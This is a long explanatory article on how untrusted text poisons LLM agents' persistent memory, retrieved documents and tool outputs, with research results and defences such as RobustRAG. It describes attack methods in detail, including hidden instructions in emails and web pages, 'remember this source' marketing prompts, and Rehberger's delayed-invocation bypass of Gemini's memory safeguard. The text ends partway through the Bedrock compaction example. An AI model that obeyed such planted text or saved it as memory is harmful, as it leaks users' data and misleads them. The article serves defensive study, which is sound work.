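# Poisoning of shared AI reasoning and memory by untrusted text

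## What is stored, who shares it and how poisoning differs from prompt injection

Memory poisoning is an attack on AI systems that keep notes. Assistants built on a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece, read web pages, emails and documents. Many now save some of what they read or work out for later tasks. An outsider who gets a false or malicious entry into those notes can influence answers long after the original page or email is gone. Where several people share one set of notes, a stranger's text can also affect users who never saw it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites real incidents involving Google's Gemini, Amazon Bedrock and other systems.

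The attack uses untrusted free text, meaning natural-language content written by someone there is no reason to trust. The usual target is an agent, which is an LLM that can use software tools to search, send mail or run code.

### What a system keeps

An LLM works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The window holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and any documents or tool results the software has added. A longer window holds more of the current session, but nothing in it carries over to the next, as *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out.

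Persistent memory is text or data that a system writes in one session and reads in later ones. Some of it is factual, such as a user's preferences or a company policy, and some records past actions and their results.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) draws on a document collection instead. Software searches the collection for passages that match the question and places them in the context window, and the model uses them to answer. The people who write the documents are often not the people who ask the questions.

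A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model produces while working towards an answer. Some agents keep their traces. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested agents that store each past query with the reasoning that followed it. For a new query, these agents show the model the three to five most similar records as worked examples.

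A skill is a stored procedure, derived from past tasks, that an agent loads and follows when a similar task appears. Like a stored fact, it may be plain text. Dash and colleagues regard skills as the higher-impact target because a skill lays out steps to execute, while a fact only informs the model's reasoning.

The KV cache holds numbers rather than text. A transformer, the network design behind most current LLMs, computes a key vector and a value vector for each piece of text it processes, and the cache stores these vectors so the system doesn't have to recompute them. Some systems reuse the vectors across requests, and the vectors can carry information from the context in which the model first computed them.

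### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Everything on this list except cached vectors returns to the model as text, and all text reaches it in the same form. Software splits the system prompt, the user's request, the retrieved passages and the stored notes into tokens (words or pieces of words) and joins them into a single sequence. The model predicts the next token from that sequence.

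*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with how databases work. A program can send a database a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the value a user typed, so the database engine never runs that value as a command. An LLM has no such separation. For example, if a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, an applicant can hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may treat that sentence as an instruction rather than as data. David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix this as completely as they fixed the equivalent flaw in databases, and he advises them to limit what a model can do when it mistakes data for instructions.

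Chat software labels text by role (system, user, tool output, the model's own reasoning), and the labels are supposed to determine how much authority the text has. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether they do. They wrapped identical web text in different role labels, trained simple classifiers to recognise the label from the model's internal activity, and ran the classifiers on a conversation about gardening. Passages of model reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning with the correct labels, 83% without labels and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text. In this test, the model's internal activity tracked the style of the text rather than its label. The measure also predicted failures. Over 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was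 highest. This suggests an extra difficulty for stored text, because the model itself phrased many of the entries, so a note that originated in a stranger's email may sound like the model's own.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Neither careful prompting nor fine-tuning produced models that did so reliably and stayed useful. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the network itself. Ordinary models represent a word by the same vector wherever it occurs, but ASIDE rotates the vectors of data, so a word in a document has a different representation from the same word in an instruction. Models built this way separated instructions from data better, even without safety training, so the confusion is partly a result of model design. Someone still has to decide which tokens count as data before the model runs,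 and it is not obvious how to classify a note that an agent wrote to itself after reading a stranger's email.

### A store, a write function and a retrieval function

Dash and colleagues define a memory system by three parts: a store *S*, a write function *W* that turns the current context into an update of the store, and a retrieval function *R* that takes a query and returns some of the entries. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, spell this out for an agent with several users. Suppose user *u* sends request *x*, and the agent gives answer *y* and takes actions *a*. The store then becomes

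*S′* = *W*(*S*, *u*, *x*, *y*, *a*).

When a user *u′* later sends request *x′*, the agent first looks up

*z* = *R*(*S′*, *u′*, *x′*)

and works out its answer from *u′*, *x′* and *z* together.

The agent's answers and actions depend on the emails and pages it has just read, so *W* can save a stranger's words even though the user typed none of them. *W* may run on an explicit command or when the model judges something worth keeping; Dash and colleagues count four such channels. The retrieval function *R* receives the user's identity, but a designer may leave that input unused. If *R* matches entries on wording alone, one user's query can retrieve another user's entries. RAG fits the same scheme, except that people or web crawlers usually write the entries.

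A stored entry can be reused within a single session, in one user's later sessions, or in the sessions of many users or agents who share a store. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing memory systems under attack, gives an example that covers the first two scopes. An email falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address.

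If an agent without persistent memory reads the email while handling an invoice and follows the instruction, one invoice leaks. When the session ends, the email drops out of the context window, so the next task starts without it.

If the agent has a memory, *W* reviews the session when it ends and saves a note that the user wants invoices forwarded. Weeks later, the user asks the agent to bill a different customer. *R* retrieves the note because it concerns invoices and puts it next to the request, where it reads like something the user once said. That invoice leaks too, and every later one may as well, without a second email from the attacker.

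The same thing can happen when a whole accounts department shares one assistant and one memory. A colleague who never received the email asks the assistant to send an invoice, *R* returns the note, and that invoice also goes to the stranger. The person who received the email is unlikely to notice, because the loss happens in other people's work.

The experiments in *No Attacker Needed* suggest that an agent will often apply one user's preference to another, even when nobody means any harm. In one case, a user tells a hospital-records agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this, and a later user who means the calendar year gets a wrong patient count with no warning. On three datasets, an earlier user's harmless entry changed between 57% and 71% of later users' runs. Yang, Li and colleagues wrote the conventions by hand so that they could cause errors in later tasks,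 and they used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The figures therefore describe what happens once a conflict exists, but give little evidence of how often one would arise in an ordinary office. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, attributes the spread generally to each agent's trust in the shared store, which can let a corrupt entry move faster than checks on individual agents can contain it.

### Prompt injection, memory poisoning and poisoned training data

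Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but obeys as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives through a document or a tool rather than from the user. Memory poisoning means getting a false or malicious entry into the store so that it influences later sessions. The invoice email can do both, because the agent may obey it immediately and also save it to the store.

An injected instruction has to be in the context window each time it is to work, as Dash and colleagues note, while poisoning needs only one successful write. Tests that cover only one session can miss poisoning's delayed effects. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) examined attacks in which content enters an agent's state in one interaction and takes effect in a later one, and found that agents with low attack success rates in a single interaction were still vulnerable to these attacks.

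The other difference is in what the text looks like. Dash and colleagues distinguish strong-signal payloads, which contain a recognisable command, from weak-signal payloads, which read like an ordinary fact or record. A false statement of company policy in a shared document contains no command, and the agent saves it because it looks useful. A filter that searches for commands would probably miss it. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still treat false data as true, so a cure for prompt injection would not stop this kind of poisoning.

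Poisoning training data, unlike poisoning stored records, changes the model's weights. The attacker corrupts the examples from which developers train a model, often so that a particular trigger in the input later produces a chosen response. Dong and colleagues point out that stored records act only as examples in the context window while the model is answering. They don't change the weights, and an operator who finds the bad entry can delete it, but must also delete any summaries or copies made from it.

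### Who the attacker is

In most of this research, the attacker is outside the system. Dash and colleagues assume the attacker cannot read or edit the store, change the system prompt, pose as the user or watch the agent's reasoning, and does not know which model is running. The attacker can only place text in a web page, document, email or tool result and wait for the agent to read it. MemoryDojo's basic setting is similar. The attacker adds text once, to a single tool result, and does not interfere with later sessions.

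Earlier work often assumed an attacker with far more access. *AgentPoison* (2024), for instance, studied one who can put records directly into the agent's memory or knowledge base. Dong and colleagues dropped that assumption, but their attacker, an ordinary user of a store that all users share, is still stronger than the outsider. This user cannot access the store directly or alter anyone else's queries, but can talk to the agent, see its replies and try again. The attacker's text also arrives in the user's role, so a label that marks web pages and tool results as untrusted would not apply to it.

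Dong and colleagues report that, across three agents and four datasets, 98.2% of the attacker's attempts produced the intended record, and the agent reproduced the malicious reasoning in 76.8% of later test queries. The memories in these tests were small, starting with four records or none. When the researchers raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the rate of reproduced reasoning fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital dataset but stayed above 80% on another and on a shopping task. Heavy use of a shared store may therefore dilute such an attack, but not reliably.

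### Three rates, and the abbreviations that hide them

An attack succeeds only if a poisoned entry gets into the store, is later retrieved, and changes what the agent does. Three rates measure these steps. The write rate is the share of attack attempts after which the poison is found in the store. The recall rate is the share of later sessions in which the system returns the stored poison to the model. The influence rate is the share of later sessions in which the agent does what the attacker intended. The influence rate means little unless its denominator is stated, because some researchers count every later session and others count only cases in which the write succeeded.

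Papers use the same abbreviations for different things. "ASR" usually stands for attack success rate, but success may mean a write, a recall or an action.

| Source | Write rate | Recall rate | Influence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues (MPBench) | ASR | no separate figure | RSR, only where the write succeeded |
| Yang and colleagues (MemoryDojo) | ISR | RSR, over all later sessions | BRT, over all later sessions |
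| Dong and colleagues (MINJA) | ISR | no separate figure | ASR, over all test queries |
| *AgentPoison* | none, since the attacker writes directly | ASR-r | ASR-a for the action, ASR-t for its real effect |

MemoryDojo has an ASR as well, but there it covers only the session in which the agent first reads the poison.

The write, recall and influence rates differ widely. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the model and no special tuning of the poison, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that A-MEM, a memory system built from linked notes, had a write rate of about 99%, a recall rate of 90% and an influence rate of 21%. For Graphiti, which stores relations in a graph, the rates were 98%, 33% and 8%. The two systems look equally exposed if only the write rate is reported. The results also depend on whether sessions or runs are counted. In 46% of the A-MEM runs, the agent carried out the attacker's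 aim in at least one later session, more than double the per-session rate of 21%.

MPBench measures how often poison influences a later session only among the attempts in which it reached the store. On OpenClaw, one of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, the poison reached the store in 34% of attempts and influenced a later session in 17% of those cases, or roughly 6% of all attempts. For the other agent, HERMES, the rates were 67% and 65%, or roughly 43% of all attempts. Even these overall rates are not directly comparable with MemoryDojo's figures, because MPBench follows each write with a question chosen to relate to the poisoned entry, while MemoryDojo counts all the ordinary tasks that come afterwards. Lin and colleagues give the same warning about their table of published attacks, in which each success rate keeps the protocol and denominator of its original paper.

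## Poisoned documents and tool outputs

Poisoned text can do harm even if the model has no persistent memory, because retrieved passages and tool results go straight into the context window. The model may read untrusted text just before it answers or acts.

### Two conditions for a poisoned passage

Many RAG systems search by meaning. A program called a retriever turns the question and every passage in the collection into vectors, and scores each passage by how similar its vector is to the question's. The model then receives the *k* highest-scoring passages, often five or ten.

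A false passage can therefore change an answer only if the retriever ranks it among the top *k* and the model then repeats its claim. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and built an attack that handles each separately. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, and can add a few passages to the collection, for example by editing Wikipedia. In the harder version, the attacker can't see the collection or try out the retriever or the model. One part of each poisoned passage states the false answer in about 30 words of ordinary prose. In this version, the other part is just the target question, which helps the passage rank highly by making it more similar to the question.

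The paper, from the 2025 USENIX Security conference, tested 100 questions from each of three datasets, with five poisoned passages per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. The Natural Questions collection holds about 2.7 million passages. Seven other models gave the false answer in 88% to 98% of cases.

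Zou and colleagues also ran simpler attacks, which show why both conditions matter. On Natural Questions, the system always retrieved passages that contained only the question, but these produced the false answer in 3% of cases. Passages that contained only the false claim made up about half of the top five results and produced the false answer 69% of the time.

Although only five of the 2.7 million passages were poisoned, the model received five passages, of which 4.8 on average were poisoned. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when, among the retrieved passages, the poisoned ones outnumber those with the correct answer.

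That claim looks too strong. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, repeated the attack on Llama-3-8B, again with five retrieved passages. With one poisoned passage per question, 60 of 100 HotpotQA responses contained the attacker's answer, compared with 96 when there were five and 17 when there were none. In 57 of those 60 cases, the poisoned passage was enough on its own. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, did hardly better, with 57 of 100.

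These counts of successful attacks include answers that mention the false claim in order to reject it. Dahal and Xiong therefore asked another LLM to judge whether each answer endorsed the claim. By that measure, one poisoned passage succeeded on 35 of 100 HotpotQA questions (nine more were uncertain) and 42 of 100 from Natural Questions. Adding an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the figures to 61 and 55. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may cope better, but no one should assume that telling a model to be careful will protect it.

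### Larger collections, chunks and web search

Several later tests more closely resembled working systems. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) expanded the collections behind standard datasets, and success rates fell consistently as more material competed with the poisoned texts. One attack, CRAG-AK, was less affected because it maximizes the effect of each poisoned text.

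Working systems also tend to split documents into short chunks and use a second model, called a reranker, to reorder the chunks the retriever finds. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much of a poisoned document's similarity to the question survives in its best chunk. At their smallest chunk size, 128, PoisonedRAG documents kept a median of 32%. The reranker reliably promoted only chunks that kept about 70% or more. Nie and colleagues' own attack, designed to account for chunking, kept 81%.

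It is unclear how far the 32% applies to the original attack. Zou and colleagues wrote passages of about 30 words plus a question, which should usually fit in one chunk, so splitting probably hurts longer poisoned documents more. The repeated question doesn't seem essential. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, deleted it from the original passages and found that 93% were still retrieved for their target questions, while a published filter missed far more of them.

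These studies all assume that the attacker can write to the collection. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied a case where almost anyone can. A deep-research agent runs many web searches and writes a long report with citations. Across 176 questions, three open-source agents took 17% to 23% of their pages from sites where the public can post, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, and they retrieved the same few pages repeatedly. For one set of 11 product questions, an agent retrieved the same YouTube video every time. An attacker who comments on such a page doesn't need to know what any particular user will ask.

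Zhang and colleagues simulated the attack by altering search results before they reached the agent, without changing the real web. When they added a comment of as few as 13 words to one result, the agents retrieved that result in 57% to 76% of runs. According to the paper's abstract, 38% to 51% of reports then cited the added text. The introduction gives the same range for a narrower measure, the share of runs that named the attacker's product after the agent had retrieved the altered result. If the introduction is right, the product appeared in somewhere between 22% and 39% of all runs.

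The rates apply to the open-source agents, because a full test of OpenAI's or Google's products would have meant poisoning real pages. Some evidence suggests that people are already trying this. After early publicity about the work, several online communities told the researchers that they had found posts meant to manipulate AI answers, and these communities changed their moderation. In a simulated attack on one of them, which discusses medical supplements, the agent recommended a made-up compound for 10% of 460 questions. Removing all user-generated pages blocked the attack but made the reports worse.

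### From a tool result to the next action

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the context window. The model then reads the whole window and writes either another tool call or a reply to the user.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give an example. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The model calls the mail tool, and the software returns the inbox as text. One message is a fake marketing email with instructions for the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The model's next output is a tool call that marks the deadline email as read. The software runs it like any other call, since it came from the model. The user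 receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

The mail tool returns whatever is in the inbox, so the attacker here didn't have to beat millions of other passages in a search. A poisoned tool result can also lead the model to act before anyone has read anything, whereas a poisoned passage usually produces a wrong answer, which a careful reader might check.

### How often injections succeed

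*AgentDojo* (2024) turned this kind of attack into a standard test, with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the tasks cover office work, banking, travel and team chat, and that the injections are placed where a stranger's text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. Code checks whether the harmful action happened, for example whether money was transferred, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

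AgentDojo used fairly simple attacks, and its tasks now look easy compared with those in a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn as including helpful instructions from third parties as well as harmful ones. An agent that ignored every instruction in a tool result would be safe from injection, but it would fail tasks that require following such instructions.

Dziemian and colleagues took their email example from a public competition in which people tried to hijack agents with injected text. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the competition with several AI developers and with government AI institutes in the UK and the US. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack generally had to trigger the harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts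 against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used ordinary tools (4.8%), followed by agents operating a computer screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers rarely know that much, but they can try more than once, and successes accumulated steadily with more attempts. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. A rate of 0.5% per attempt is still a concern for an agent that reads thousands of outside messages a day.

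The competition's models date from 2025, and there is some evidence that successors to the weaker ones resist attacks better. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, which suggests the models share some weaknesses.

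More recent tests give higher numbers. In *INFUSE* (2026), an LLM judge found that 19.6% of attacked runs ended with the agent compromised, while programmed checks put the figure at 15.4%. Both figures are averages over many models, some of them old. GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as something it had to do before the user's task, which it still finished in 94.3% of attacked runs. A user who got the expected result would have little reason to investigate.

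*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in documents that a model had to use to produce compliance paperwork. The injections succeeded in 10.7% of cases against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 84% to 90% against three small open-weight models. Four of the attack types, including attempts to override the model's instructions or extract data, almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 5, so most of its failures must have come from other types.

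That 10.7% doesn't show that the newer model is worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 1.0% in the competition, because the tasks, the attacks and the definition of success all differ. Results from tests that developers commission are also hard to compare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, writes injections for 85 recorded agent runs. The report advises caution in comparing models because Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models. Across the tests, the best models resist most injections, but none of the models tested resists all of them.

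### Voting across passages

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) proposes RobustRAG, a defence that doesn't depend on the model spotting the poison. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, then combines the answers. A poisoned passage can corrupt the answer based on it, but not the answers based on other passages.

Suppose a system retrieves ten passages for a multiple-choice question. Seven lead the model to the right answer, one leads it to a wrong answer, and two lead it to output "I don't know". The right answer wins by 7 votes to 1.

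An attacker now replaces some of the ten. The most damaging choice is to replace passages that support the right answer with passages that support the rival, because each replacement takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Replacing two makes the vote 5 to 3, and the right answer still wins. Replacing three makes it 4 to 4. In general, if the winner has *v* votes and the runner-up has *r*, an attacker who replaces *m* passages cannot change the result as long as

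*v* − *r* > 2*m*.

Here the lead is 6, which is more than 4 but not more than 6. The attacker's text makes no difference, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works.

Xiang and colleagues mainly consider an attacker whose added passages push the lowest-ranked genuine ones out of the top ten. They count the votes of the remaining genuine passages and require a lead larger than the number of added passages. If three added passages push out three supporters of the right answer, the remaining vote is 4 to 1, and a lead of three isn't enough. If they push out one supporter and the two passages that gave no answer, the vote is 6 to 1, and the result is safe because the lead of five exceeds three.

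Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing any passage. In another version, the model predicts the next word from each passage separately, and the probabilities for each possible word are added up. A probability can't exceed 1, so no single passage can dominate the total.

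Xiang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions against any attack that corrupted one passage out of ten. Accuracy on short-answer questions was higher against the attacks they tried, at 51% to 72%, and the attacker's answer came out at most 15% of the time. Answering took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as with ordinary RAG. The models were small and are now old, but the vote-counting argument doesn't depend on the model.

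### When one attacker supplies many passages

The guarantee depends on how many passages are corrupted, and an attacker can write more than one. When five of ten passages were corrupted, RobustRAG could no longer guarantee its answer to any question. In the original PoisonedRAG tests, nearly all the retrieved passages came from the attacker, so a vote among them would have produced the false answer.

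Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version of the keyword method with five retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, among cases with a clear verdict, 23% of answers supported the false claim with one poisoned passage and 57% with five. On HotpotQA, the figures were 38% and 71%. Xiang and colleagues say their method needs useful genuine passages to outnumber malicious ones, and they suggest that systems should also reduce the number of malicious passages before the vote. They think it is realistic to expect few malicious passages in web search, because an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results.

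That may be too optimistic for narrow topics covered by only a few pages. A system could give each website one vote instead of each passage, but one person can run several websites, and a site like Reddit carries text from a huge number of people. A fair vote requires identifying which passages come from independent authors, and that can't be done from the text alone.

The passages a deep research agent retrieves may not be independent, even if they have different authors. *FORGE* (2026) points out that these agents use what they find early on to decide what to search for next. One misleading page can change the plan and lead the agent to more poisoned pages. If the agent holds a vote among the passages at the end, the first page has already influenced which ones are included.

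### Questions that need several passages

Answering from each passage alone also works poorly when no passage contains the whole answer. Suppose a user asks where the director of a film was born. One passage names the director, and another gives that person's birthplace. From either passage alone, the model can only say that it doesn't know.

A poisoned passage can make this worse. If it states a false birthplace for the film's director in one sentence, it may be the only passage that yields an answer. In RobustRAG's default settings for short answers, a keyword is kept if it appears in at least 20% of the answers given or in three of them, whichever is lower. When nine passages give no answer and the poisoned one does, its keyword appears in 100% of the answers given and is kept. The certificate correctly offers no guarantee here, but the user still gets the false answer.

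This might help to explain the results on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts. According to the LLM judge, the keyword method did no better there than no defence against one poisoned passage, but on Natural Questions it cut endorsements of the false claim from 42% to 20%.

Larger groups are a partial remedy. If the model reads three passages at a time, it can combine facts within a group, and in one test this removed a seven-point loss of accuracy on clean questions. But ten passages then produce only four votes, so each corrupted group counts for much more. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simple ones and voting on each, but leave this to future work.

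Isolation stops poison that works only when the model combines it with a genuine passage, but such attacks seem rare. Dahal and Xiong searched for them in 311 cases and found seven with the smaller Llama model and none with the larger one.

### Documents, tool outputs and memory compared

Voting does little for most tool outputs. There is usually only one copy of an email, and no second source can confirm the request in it. Checks therefore have to examine the text itself or the action that follows, and designs such as CaMeL restrict which actions untrusted text can influence. Persistent memory differs from tool outputs because the agent writes the entry and may read it long after the original text is gone.

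| | Retrieved documents | Tool outputs | Persistent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write | Anyone who can edit or publish a page that the system searches; insiders, for a private collection | Anyone whose text the tool returns, such as the sender of an email | The agent, which may copy or summarise a stranger's text; other users, if they share the store |
| How long the text lasts | Until someone corrects or removes it in the collection | Usually until the session ends, unless the agent saves it or calls the tool again | Until someone deletes the entry and any copies or summaries of it |
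| Who else reads it | Every user whose question retrieves it | Usually nobody outside the session | The same user in later sessions; every user of a shared store |
| Where a check can go | When a document enters the collection, after retrieval, or when the system combines answers | Before the model reads the result, or before the software runs the next action | Before the agent saves an entry, when the system retrieves it, or before the next action |

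## How untrusted text becomes a stored memory

Whether a stranger's text ends up in an agent's memory depends on what makes the agent write to memory and on who or what chooses the content. Dash and colleagues used these two criteria to sort memory writes into four channels: the agent follows an explicit instruction to remember something, applies a standing policy to save useful facts, compacts a long history into a summary, or distills a finished task into a skill.

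In Dash and colleagues' scheme, each channel has a trigger that makes a write possible and a decision function φ that takes the current context and returns 1 if the write should go ahead and 0 if it shouldn't. For an explicit instruction, φ returns 1 as soon as the agent detects the instruction, and the instruction supplies the content. They call this a direct write. The other three channels produce inferred writes, in which the model judges what is worth keeping. A write attack succeeds if the memory store afterwards contains the attacker's intended instruction or a paraphrase of it.

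### Nine weaknesses

Dash and colleagues list nine weaknesses that let a stranger use these channels, grouped by whether the fault lies in the model, in the prompts that govern memory, or in the surrounding software.

| Level | Weakness | Channels affected |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model can't reliably separate instructions from data | Explicit instruction |
| Model | The model loses track of which source a statement came from | Standing policy, compaction |
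| Prompt | The policy on what to save is vague | Standing policy |
| Prompt | The compaction prompt doesn't distinguish trusted from untrusted sources | Compaction |
| System | Nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and the store | Explicit instruction, standing policy, compaction |
| System | User messages, documents, tool results and old memories share one context window | Explicit instruction, standing policy, compaction |
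| System | An outsider can bring on compaction by supplying long text | Compaction |
| System | Nothing inspects a new skill before the agent saves it | Skill |
| System | An agent that refines its own skills builds on any bad step they contain | Skill |

The level of a weakness determines who can fix it. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model can rewrite a prompt or add a check, but it can't retrain the model. Seven of the nine weaknesses are in prompts or software, so the company could at least reduce them. The most general weakness is that the software saves whatever the agent decides to save, without checking it first. Dash and colleagues list this separately for skills, but the same check is missing in all four channels.

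### An explicit instruction to remember

Many assistants save a fact when a user asks them to, storing what they are told without further reasoning. But a web page or an email can contain the same kind of request, and the model may follow it as if the user had typed it.

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to place advertising in the memory of AI assistants. Their websites had buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security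 products. Some prompts also contained instructions to save whole passages of marketing copy.

The researchers traced the practice to free tools, including the software package CiteMET, that supply the buttons ready-made. Their marketing presents the tools as a way to build a presence in AI memory. CiteMET's maker told de Wet that the word "remember" was never meant to be coercive (*Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*, 2026).

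These prompts don't quite fit the weakness that Dash and colleagues describe, because the text reaches the assistant as the user's own message. A label for untrusted web pages would apply only if the software also recorded that a link had filled in the message.

Microsoft counted attempts but gave no figure for how many people clicked the buttons or how many memories changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft says that in Copilot, its own assistant, it filters known injection patterns, separates user instructions from outside content, and lets users view and delete saved memories. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

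Google's assistant, Gemini, guarded against commands hidden in documents by generally not calling sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while it was processing untrusted data. Techzine reports that Google and other developers restricted changes to long-term memory after the security researcher Johann Rehberger planted false memories in ChatGPT.

Rehberger then found a way around Gemini's safeguard. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025) describes how he uploaded a document with hidden instructions and asked Gemini for a summary. The instructions made Gemini write in the summary that it would save false facts about the user if the user's next message contained a common reply, such as "yes". The summary ended with a question that invited that reply. When the user gave it, Gemini treated the save as the user's own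 request and called the memory tool.

The safeguard failed because it covered only the moment when Gemini read the document. The planted condition stayed in the conversation and took effect at the next message, which came from the user. Rehberger recommends that once untrusted text has entered a conversation, the assistant ask for confirmation before any sensitive action.

Rehberger reported the problem to Google in December 2024, more than a year after reporting the underlying technique. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, and left open whether the product team would fix it. Rehberger promised to update his post if anything changed, and the post has no mention of a fix. Gemini shows a notice with a link to the saved entries when it saves a memory, so an attentive user could catch the false ones.

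### A standing policy to save useful facts

Some agents save memories without a specific instruction to do so. Their system prompt contains a standing policy on what to save, and any text that arrives during a task can trigger a write if the model decides it fits the policy. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, had roughly this kind of policy in the version that Dash and colleagues examined, which was told to save relevant or important information.

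An attacker's text only has to look worth keeping for an agent to store it. For example, a network guide might include a false statement that staff must re-enter their passwords on a certain site to stay connected. An agent that reads the guide while helping with a Wi-Fi problem could save this as company policy, then repeat it to the user months later.

A false record of a past task can also become a stored memory. Some agents store what they did, how they did it and whether it worked, and they repeat methods that succeeded. An attacker can write a log in the same format and include a step that fetches a file from the attacker's server. The agent may save the log as its own experience and later fetch the file itself.

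Two of the nine weaknesses combine here. The policy is too vague to exclude the false rule, and the model loses track of where the rule came from, so it can give the guide as much weight as the user.

Dash and colleagues suggest that the simplest first defence is a narrower policy stating exactly what an agent may store. Such a policy would stop an email assistant from saving anything about network passwords. It would do less for an IT assistant that is supposed to remember network rules, because the policy would also allow it to save a false rule.

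The false rule in the network guide is a weak-signal payload. The conditional command that Rehberger used against Gemini is a strong-signal one because its condition is visible in the document. Dash and colleagues found that all four prompt injection detectors they tested caught fewer weak-signal payloads than strong-signal ones.

Signal strength is probably better thought of as a scale, because the boundary between weak and strong signals is not very clear. Dash and colleagues list statements about what the user prefers or requires among the markers of a strong signal, but one of their examples of a weak-signal false fact is an email stating what the user requires. Such a sentence gives no command, but it indicates how the agent should treat the user from then on, and a real user's assistant could properly write the same sentence.

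The evidence for this channel comes from benchmarks, and none of the product cases here clearly illustrates it. That may be because real cases are hard to notice. A false fact that an agent saved because it seemed useful looks much like a true one, whereas an advertiser's command leaves a searchable trace in a link.

### Compaction of a long history

A long task eventually fills the context window. To continue, the software has the model summarise the history, then replaces the history with the summary. Some agents also summarise each session when it ends and save the result for the next one. An event in the software triggers each summary, and its content depends on the summarisation prompt and what the model treats as important.

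An attacker can influence when compaction happens and what it keeps. Long documents bring the context window closer to its limit, which makes compaction more likely while the false claim is still there. Repeating the claim in different words and places can make it seem important enough to keep. In the test cases that Dash and colleagues wrote, the claim appears at least three times, spread out so that no single instance looks odd. They class this attack as strong-signal because of the repetition, but a filter that checks one passage at a time might detect very little.

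In October 2025, security researchers Royce Lu and Jay Chen of Palo Alto Networks demonstrated a compaction attack in Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*. They made a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. When a session ends, a model summarises it using a standard prompt. Bedrock can keep the summary for up to 365 days and adds it to the agent's system instructions in later sessions.

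The attack ran as follows:

1. The user asked the assistant to read a web page about national parks. The page contained instructions that a human visitor couldn't see.
2. The assistant gave a normal answer about the parks. The hidden text had nothing to do with the question and was aimed at the later summarising step, so the reply showed no sign of it.
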